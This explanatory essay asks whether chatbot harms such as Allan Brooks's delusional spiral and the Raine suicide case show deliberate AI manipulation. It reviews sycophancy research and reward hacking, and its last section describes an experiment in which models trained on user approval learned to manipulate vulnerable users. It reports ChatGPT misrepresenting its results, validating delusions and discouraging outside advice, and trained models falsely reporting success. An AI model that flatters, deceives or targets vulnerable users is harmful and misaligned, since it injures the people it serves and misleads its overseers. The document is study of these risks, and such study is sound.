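# Whether engagement-driven chatbot harms are evidence about deliberate manipulation by misaligned AI

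## The chat harms and the two ways of reading them

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known AI chatbot, had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025. People used it for recipes and work emails, and also to talk about divorce and loneliness. That year, journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers began to describe users whose long conversations with chatbots had left them much worse off. Some had come to believe that they had made a world-changing discovery or were a religious figure. Some had withdrawn from family and work, and some had killed themselves. Many accounts attributed the harm partly to chatbots' readiness to agree with users and praise them, which also makes chatbots pleasant to come back to.

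By then, AI safety researchers had worried for years about a different kind of manipulation, in which an AI system with its own aims would influence people to achieve them. People disagree about whether the harms that have happened are evidence about this kind of manipulation, partly because they use the word "manipulation" for several things.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He had no history of mental illness. When he remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. Over the next three weeks, he and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers change over time. New York Times reporters obtained the full transcript and counted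 300 hours of conversation, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. DT Next syndicated their article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence, soon wrote programs to test the theory against the encryption that protects payments. It made little headway but reported success. It urged him to warn the authorities, drafted his messages to the US National Security Agency and others, and suggested that he call himself a security researcher on LinkedIn. When almost nobody answered, it told him this was because his findings were so serious, and that at least one agency was probably watching him. Brooks asked more than 50 times for a reality check, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

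*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a Toronto Life magazine article, adds details relevant to motive. ChatGPT told Brooks that the next stage needed a paid subscription, which he bought. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT responded sympathetically and assured Brooks that he did not need his brother to believe him. It also urged him to back it up, ideally on paper, so that humanity could rediscover it if something went wrong. By the middle of the month he was spending more than ten hours a day in the chat.

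Google's chatbot Gemini helped to end the episode, but only at the second attempt. Brooks had first described the theory to Gemini in leading terms, and Gemini replied that if the theory held up he would rank with the greatest minds in history. A week later he asked neutrally, presenting the theory as a hypothetical, and Gemini gave odds "approaching 0%". He then carried each chatbot's answers to the other for half an hour until ChatGPT conceded. The Times reporters afterwards gave excerpts of the transcript to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each to write the next reply. Wherever they entered the conversation, both answered much as ChatGPT had. This was a journalists' experiment on one transcript. It gave the models fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and newer models have since replaced them. Still, the results make it hard to credit Gemini with better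 character. A fresh conversation and a neutral question seem to be what helped Brooks.

It is uncertain how ill Brooks was. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist, whom he began seeing in July, did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the company had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

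### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a California high-school student, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia summary of the case, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them what he was going through. *From murders to suicides*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that they produced his chat logs and also claim that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts.

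OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. OpenAI has also blamed his misuse of the product. The case is at an early stage. A Superior Court of California order (2026) lists it alongside Brooks's suit in one coordinated proceeding, and in August 2026 the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

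The two sides' accounts of the chat logs could both be true. A chatbot writes each reply anew, based on the conversation so far, so it could have recommended help a hundred times and still have written what the parents allege in other replies.

### Sycophancy, engagement, dependence, misalignment

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got a rough measure of it in Brooks's case by running OpenAI's safety tools over a stretch of more than 200 messages. The tools classed 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 percent as flattery of Brooks's uniqueness. OpenAI had withdrawn an update for excessive flattery days before the conversation began.

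Engagement means how much and how often people use a product, as measured by return visits, time spent or messages sent. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the Times that the company optimises ChatGPT for retention, not engagement, meaning that it wants people to return regularly without staying for hours. Return visits are also a form of engagement, so her distinction answers only part of the complaint. Dependence means relying on a chatbot for company, judgment or decisions and finding it hard to stop. Brooks, who came to trust ChatGPT over his brother, depended on it for judgment.

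A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Whether a flattering chatbot is misaligned therefore depends on what its developers wanted, and people disagree about that. Suppose a company wanted an honest assistant, measured success by customers' ratings, and got a flatterer. The flattery is then reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way the designers did not want, and the model is misaligned in at least a weak sense. Now suppose the company wanted people to come back and was content for flattery to bring them. The model then does what the company trained it to do, and if anyone is manipulating users, it is the company. Eight US state attorneys general took this second view in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states present sycophancy as evidence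 of a company working to manipulate users and build dependency. In their complaints, the states raise "rogue" AI agents that deceive their own users as a separate concern.

### What would make manipulation deliberate

An AI manipulates someone deliberately when it chooses to influence them as a means to its own goal, tailors the influence to them, and depends on their not seeing what it is doing. This definition yields four tests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the material for them and sorts existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

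The influence must serve a goal. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this incentive appears as a path from the system's output, through the user's state of mind, to its reward. A chatbot trained partly on thumbs-up ratings has this incentive, because its reply changes the user's mood and the mood affects the rating. But a system may never act on an incentive, because it may lack the data, training or ability to do so. In the Brooks transcript, the paid upgrade and the paper back-ups are natural next steps in a story about a lone genius and his sentient machine, though they look at first like attempts to raise OpenAI's revenue and help the chatbot survive.

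Deliberate manipulation also requires the system to have some understanding of its target. A new memory feature let ChatGPT draw on Brooks's earlier chats, and he had told it that he always felt destined for something greater. But messages that suit him are weak evidence by themselves, because a program that continues a conversation in the user's own terms will produce them without having identified his weaknesses.

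A system's choice of means can also be evidence of intent. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One practical test they discuss is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. If flattery stopped working on a user and the system switched to guilt or alarm, and kept switching until the user stayed, planning would be the natural explanation. A single transcript cannot provide this evidence because it records only one course of events.

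The last item on the list is concealment, which requires a false statement that protects the influence. ChatGPT told Brooks that it was reporting itself to OpenAI staff, which it had no means of doing, but by then the delusion was over. An exchange on 13 May comes closer to concealment, because Brooks asked whether the whole thing was a role-playing loop and ChatGPT insisted that it was real. Both a manipulator and a program continuing a role-play would give that answer.

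Harm is not one of the tests. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a separate axis and point out that people disagree about which influences are harmful. A simpler reason to leave it out here is that a death shows how much is at stake but not whether the harm was deliberate, since accidents can kill too.

Some philosophers define manipulation much more broadly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the common view that manipulation must be hidden. A father who repeatedly tells his daughter that he will be sick with fear if she travels to New York is manipulating her openly. On Klenk's definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness", but renamed it "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because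 readers kept picturing someone lazy. In one of the examples, designers who send app notifications to raise engagement no matter what are manipulating users, while designers who choose notifications because they remind users of a reason to act are not.

By this standard, a company that tuned a chatbot for return visits without caring whether users had good reason to return would be manipulating them, even if it had no secret plan. The chatbot itself would be manipulating them only if it had aims. Klenk concedes that the definition covers a lot of ordinary selling, but answers that manipulation is not always wrong. Carroll and colleagues have a different concern about broad definitions. If a definition ignores intent altogether, a system that finds a covert and harmful trick by trying things at random counts as a manipulator. Two people who define manipulation differently can therefore agree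 on every fact about Brooks and still disagree about whether ChatGPT manipulated him.

A system could pass all four tests without being the kind of AI that safety researchers fear most. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compares training an AI to being an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help the child. Others are sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or schemers, who have their own agendas and behave well until they get the job. All three can do well at the interview, and the child can judge them only by their behaviour.

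Cotra's sycophant is a system whose overriding motive is approval, which makes it more extreme than a chatbot that flatters. Cotra imagines one that covertly releases pathogens to impress people with its quick cures. Such a system would manipulate people deliberately to win approval. The schemer also manipulates people, but it seeks approval only as a disguise, which it drops once nobody can correct it. Cotra uses "misaligned" only for models that competently pursue goals at odds with human interests, and applies the word to both. Everyday flattery could come from a sycophant, a schemer, or a system with no goals at all.

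### The two readings

On the product-failure reading, the chat harms come from what companies reward and have no bearing on whether an AI would manipulate anyone on purpose. Its defenders can explain the Brooks transcript without assuming that ChatGPT had goals. People like praise, so training on their ratings makes praise more likely. Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University research centre and a former OpenAI board member, reviewed the transcript and described chatbots as improvisers that build on whatever the scene already contains. After a few hours, the scene contained a genius on the verge of a breakthrough, and advice to get some sleep would not have fit. Brooks had supplied most of the material himself, including the butler's name, which came from an old joke with his friends. Models from two rival companies continued the same scene when the reporters gave it to them, which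 would be unlikely if ChatGPT had been pursuing a goal of its own. And when Brooks raised good counter-arguments, ChatGPT gave in, apologised at length and wrote him a "gaslighting log" of its own misconduct, although an agent with a plan would have had good reason to protect it.

Psychiatric work lends this reading some support. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a user's biases and a chatbot's agreeableness reinforce each other, so that neither alone accounts for the risk. A conversation in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs is a delusional spiral. The paper attributes beliefs to a chatbot only in the sense that it can play a character who holds them. A more general argument, which Cotra reports from optimists about AI, is that advanced models may turn out to be tools or creatures of habit without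 long-term goals, and that talk of sycophants and schemers may be too anthropomorphic.

The open-route reading considers what the conversation achieved, whatever the motive. In less than three weeks, a chatbot using only text got a man with a job, friends and no psychiatric history to write to intelligence agencies, discount his brother and check for black vans before he left the house. He was suspicious for much of that time and said so, but nothing in the product stopped it. The argument is that if a system can do this without a plan, by following the user's lead, a system with a plan has the same means and need not wait for the user to supply the story. The parents in the Raine case allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them. If a court accepted this, it would be a grimmer example, since a human manipulator would also try to cut a person off from other advice.

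People who hold this view are also not reassured when the harms are called "only sycophancy". They argue that the child in Cotra's story cannot tell the sycophant from the schemer by watching them work, and that a company that cannot keep its product from flattering a man into a crisis has not shown that it can stop something subtler. They are inferring a larger danger from a smaller one, which assumes that a chatbot able to inflate someone's existing hopes could also steer him toward something he does not want.

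*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. It then lists AI-associated psychosis and self-harm among the consequences of manipulation, without first establishing that a hidden objective was involved. The two readings disagree about whether one played any part in cases like Brooks's.

### Four claims under one name

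"Evidence about manipulation" can mean evidence for any of four claims, and a case may be highly relevant to one claim but barely relevant to another.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition claim | AI systems are inclined to manipulate people deliberately | Conduct that passes the four tests, in more than one setting |
| Training claim | Ordinary commercial training can produce manipulative behaviour nobody asked for | Models that acquire the behaviour under such training and lack it otherwise |
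| Route claim | Conversation alone can move people to serious harm, or to serve an AI's ends | People who believed or did something because of what a chatbot wrote |
| Guard claim | Existing checks would miss or tolerate such influence | Harmful influence that got past the checks, or that a company saw and let through |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A chatbot with no aims could still talk people into disaster, which would make the route claim true but give no evidence about the disposition claim. An AI could also be inclined to manipulate people but be too clumsy to succeed. The guard claim can be true in two ways, since a check may fail to detect flattery or may detect it but allow it because customers like it.

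Sorted like this, the readings overlap less than their advocates suppose. The core of the product-failure reading is that the chat harms don't support the disposition claim, while the open-route reading consists of the route and guard claims, so someone could consistently accept both. The training claim is harder to assign because both sides can use it. Anyone who blames the harms on what companies reward accepts that commercial training can produce harmful behaviour by accident, at least where the company did not want the flattery. The open-route side can then ask why the accident should stop at flattery, and whether the same pressure might teach a model to choose its methods and hide them. Experiments on training bear on that question more directly than transcripts do. There is also a separate question, about people rather than training, of whether someone whose hopes a chatbot can inflate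 can also be led to act against those hopes.

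## How user approval and usage figures shaped the chatbots

Developers can draw on users' reactions in training, to score the model's answers, and before launch, to choose between finished versions. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### From base model to launch

Developers start with a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on good responses written by people or by existing models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make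 high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The score is called the reward signal, and OpenAI combines several of them. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. Approval training means that part of the reward comes from users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. The weight on each signal matters a great deal because training pushes the model towards whatever raises the total.

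OpenAI then tests the candidate. In offline evaluations, the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Staff who know the Model Spec well spend time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations mainly test whether the model would help a malicious user. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. It compares the two groups' thumbs ratings, usage patterns and choices between answers shown side by side. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, which it had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. Each update combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately.

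### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users on X and Reddit were soon baiting it into absurd compliments. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that one user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and it replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

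The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings signal contributed.

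Two employees gave their own explanations, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first words, that had unintended effects. If McLaughlin is right, some of the flattery came from written instructions and not from the reward. OpenAI's first repair, late on Sunday 27 April, changed those instructions, but this doesn't prove him right, since new instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

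Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the favourable figures against a few people's impressions. It launched the model based on the figures and later called this the wrong decision.

In November 2025, The New York Times published a more critical account of OpenAI's internal decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times reported that a candidate version labelled HH did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway to put engagement first. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on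 testers raised concerns about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on whether the company missed a vague warning or overruled a specific one, but they agree that OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions than to its staff's judgment.

### How a small change in weights can tip the result

Suppose a developer scores each answer as (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval, where *w* is the weight on users' reactions. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality but only 0.5 for approval, because criticism disappoints people. A flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

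The candid answer then scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At a weight of 0.40, the candid answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. At 0.45, the flattering answer does, 0.68 to 0.665. Suppose the weight starts at 0.35 and the developer is considering two changes that would each raise it by 0.05. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so each passes when staff test it separately, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI similarly said that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have tipped the scales toward flattery when combined.

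The tipping point also depends on how much users approve of the flattering answer. If they rated it only 0.6, it would win only if the weight exceeded 0.75.

Real training makes the higher-reward answer more likely rather than certain, and how much more likely depends on how hard the developer pushes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard version, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the push. Suppose the base model gives the two answers in the example equally often. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer's reward is higher by 0.12, and the trained model flatters about 77 percent of the time when β is 10 and about 97 percent when β is 30. With a weight of 0.3, the candid answer's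 reward is higher by 0.09, and the model flatters only about 6 percent of the time when β is 30. Training harder therefore makes the model more flattering or more honest depending on which answer has the higher reward, even if the difference is small.

Shapira and colleagues add that the size of the shift also depends on the base model, since training has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses a false belief. Average rewards can also mislead. Corrections may score higher on average while a few agreeable answers score extremely high, and those few can dominate under strong optimisation. In their analysis, the bias comes from the reward, and ultimately from people when their preferences supply the reward, rather than from optimisation itself. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments. They also derive a remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough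 to stop sycophancy from rising during training.

### Whether people do prefer flattery

The toy example assumes that users approve of flattery more than candour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of this assumption, eighteen months before the GPT-4o update. It followed up a hypothesis from Cotra and others that training on human judgments would produce answers that appeal to people but are wrong. Five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all gave warmer feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions when challenged with "are you sure?"

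To find out why, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid raters had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest: no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favored truthful answers. When the researchers used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select answers more and more strongly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The assistants are now obsolete, but the incentive was documented before OpenAI added its thumbs signal.

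Agreement is often correct, which weakens this kind of analysis. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement in three sets of human choices between two answers. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They then subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

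| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models on an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

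These figures count against the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, and in two of them agreement helped an answer more when the user was right. The exception, Chatbot Arena, is also the closest of the three to ChatGPT's situation, because ordinary users there were judging answers for themselves. They favoured agreement most on mistaken claims about morals and relationships, where a friend might need to disagree. In the same dataset the overall gap rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. What a model learns from approval therefore depends heavily on whose approval a company collects and how it asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model simply to agree, even if the raters intended something more discerning.

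They also examined two other routes to sycophancy. In one experiment, an AI judge scored a small model's answers during training, using criteria that emphasised supportiveness, empathy and other values the researchers had picked as likely to favour sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without any training. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, so user ratings are not the only source of sycophancy.

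Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgments that are not really the user's own, or with actions that go against the user's values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

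The ratings differed when the transcript showed that harm had actually happened. Users who showed signs of having been led astray when they let Claude make a moral judgment or an important decision for them gave far fewer thumbs up than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more than average. The first group often expressed regret, which explains their low ratings, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. Approval is therefore least useful for detecting the kind of harm that Allan Brooks suffered. These are correlations, however. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid one. People who come looking for validation may also be generous raters.

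Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, and Anthropic's researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then selected the best answer from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed as the batches grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had reliably penalised them. This training had therefore removed most of the preference for disempowering answers that users apparently showed, but it did little to discourage them, and the model sometimes chose one when a better answer was available.

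### Approval, return visits and a model that wants company

People who say chatbots are "built for engagement" may mean that a developer trained the model on users' approval, that a company released whichever version users returned to most, or that the model itself tries to keep people talking. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said that it teaches its models partly with thumbs ratings and had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that training on user approval went much further than thumbs ratings. People involved in the training described a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", based on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed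 users millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

The evidence that OpenAI chose versions by return visits is good but less direct. OpenAI acknowledges that A/B results decided the April launch and that usage patterns are among the things it compares. The claim that return visits in particular decided it rests mainly on the Times investigation. According to The Decoder's summary of that investigation, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had made daily and weekly return rates the key measures of success. In October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company set out to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.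 More documents may come out, since Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

Choosing between versions can produce a flattering chatbot even if the developer never trains on user ratings. A developer might train only for accuracy and end up with ten versions that differ slightly in manner. If it releases the one people return to most, and does the same with each update, the chatbot will drift towards whatever manner brings people back, even if nobody at the company knows what that manner is. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a LessWrong post, argues that this pressure is hard to avoid. Changing one line of a chatbot's instructions can affect its answers to every question, so companies rely on A/B tests to catch mistakes, and these tests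 usually favour retention. Selection alone is probably a weaker force than reinforcement learning, because a company chooses among a handful of versions while reinforcement learning compares enormous numbers of answers.

A model that seeks engagement would choose its words because they keep users talking or bring them back. The behavior in these accounts of GPT-4o can be explained without assuming that it did this. The Decoder writes that HH agreed with users "just to keep the conversation going", which sounds like a motive, but the staff who complained were judging its tone and did not test whether it would change tactics if flattery stopped working.

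The time period a reward covers also matters. A thumbs-up rewards an effect on the user's mood in the next few minutes. A reward based on whether the user came back next week would favour anything that brought the user back, including dependence. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people come to regret, but if the company measured satisfaction by return visits, it would reward its models for encouraging habitual use.

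### What OpenAI intended

The product-failure reading is strongest for GPT-4o. Training rewarded user approval and weakened a check on flattery, and OpenAI based the launch decision on users' reactions. That is enough to explain why the model flattered people without assuming it had an aim. A schemer and a system with no goals can both flatter, so the flattery is very weak evidence about which kind of model OpenAI had.

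But by its own account, OpenAI did not intend these effects either, and it noted that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. If this is right, OpenAI tried to make a better assistant and got one that urged people into impulsive actions, while its test results mostly looked fine. That is reward hacking, and it makes the model misaligned in the weak sense. Even if the episode is called a product failure, it is a mild case of the problem that safety researchers worry about, in which training produces something other than what the developer wanted. It supports the training claim, at least for sycophancy.

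How much support it gives depends on whether the company really didn't want the behaviour. This is easy to believe of the extreme version of late April, since OpenAI withdrew it after four days. It is harder to believe of GPT-4o's everyday agreeableness. The March version that the company restored was sycophantic too, as Mint reports, and staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, then gave it back to paying customers when they protested. In October, Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. The company retired it in February 2026, partly because officials found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable by design, though no court has established this, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes.

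Commercial motives explain only part of the delay. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them to save the model. A company could keep an agreeable chatbot for such users' sake as well as its own. Whatever its motives, OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o after learning how it behaved. From then on, the behaviour was no longer an unexpected result of training, so it is evidence for the guard claim, which covers harmful influence that a company sees and allows.

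The April model also showed little sign of choosing its targets. It praised people who were plainly baiting it as a joke, which a manipulator that could tell they were joking would have had no reason to do.

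## Whether training for approval can produce manipulation by itself

GPT-4o flattered all users alike, but training on approval might also teach a model to choose which users to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers, and never instructed the chatbots to manipulate anyone.

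### An experiment with simulated users

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a proper one.

| Setting | What led to a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical advice |
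| Booking help | Silence about an error in the booking tool, which the user could not see | To report false success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Action advice | An undecided user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

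These conversations lasted one or two exchanges each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 different openings for them, and two smaller language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

The current version of the chatbot talked to users, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They trained the chatbot on these with an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then repeated the process with the new version. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas many other methods need two answers to the same question. It has no special way of searching for manipulative tactics, but a chatbot's replies vary at random, and if one that is slightly warmer about a harmful plan gets a better rating, the next version is slightly warmer more often.

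It was not obvious that this would lead to manipulation, because the model's safety training opposed the answers that earned the highest reward. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour was not specific to one small model. They concede that the action-advice setting was unrealistic, because it assumed that users who took the harmful action would be glad they had.

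### Why 2 percent of users was enough

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful answers. That assumption is reasonable for booking help, since customers cannot see a failed tool call, but not for therapy talk, where many people would rather hear an uncomfortable truth than be encouraged to do something they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The other users were described as independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

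Suppose an ordinary answer scores 0.5 with all users, while a manipulative answer scores 1 with vulnerable users and 0 with the rest.

| What the model does | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the ordinary answer | 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always gives the manipulative answer | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 | 0.02 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 | 0.51 |

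Training discourages manipulating everyone because that would sharply lower the score. But manipulating only vulnerable users raises the score, however few of them there are, because scores with other users don't drop. Training can still reinforce this behavior even though the average rises by just 0.01, because it acts on individual conversations, and a manipulative answer to a vulnerable user scores twice as much as an ordinary one.

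The example assumes that the model can tell who is vulnerable. Each vulnerable user it manipulates adds 0.5 to the total, and each ordinary user it manipulates subtracts 0.5. There are 49 ordinary users for every vulnerable one, so even if the model manipulates every vulnerable user, targeting lowers the total if it also manipulates more than about one in 49 ordinary users. The background notes in the experiment made the two groups easy to separate. Williams and colleagues found that the notes did not have to reveal who was gullible, because other differences between the groups also worked. The model needs some visible sign that correlates with the ratings. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier chats may see many such signs, though they would be less reliable than notes written for an experiment.

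Companies would get little warning from the figures they usually watch. A rise in average satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.51 looks like a small improvement. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with the sycophancy tests Sharma and colleagues published in 2023 and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often stayed the same as the original model's, even for models trained only with exploitable users. When 2 percent of the users were exploitable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

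### Safety training and AI judges

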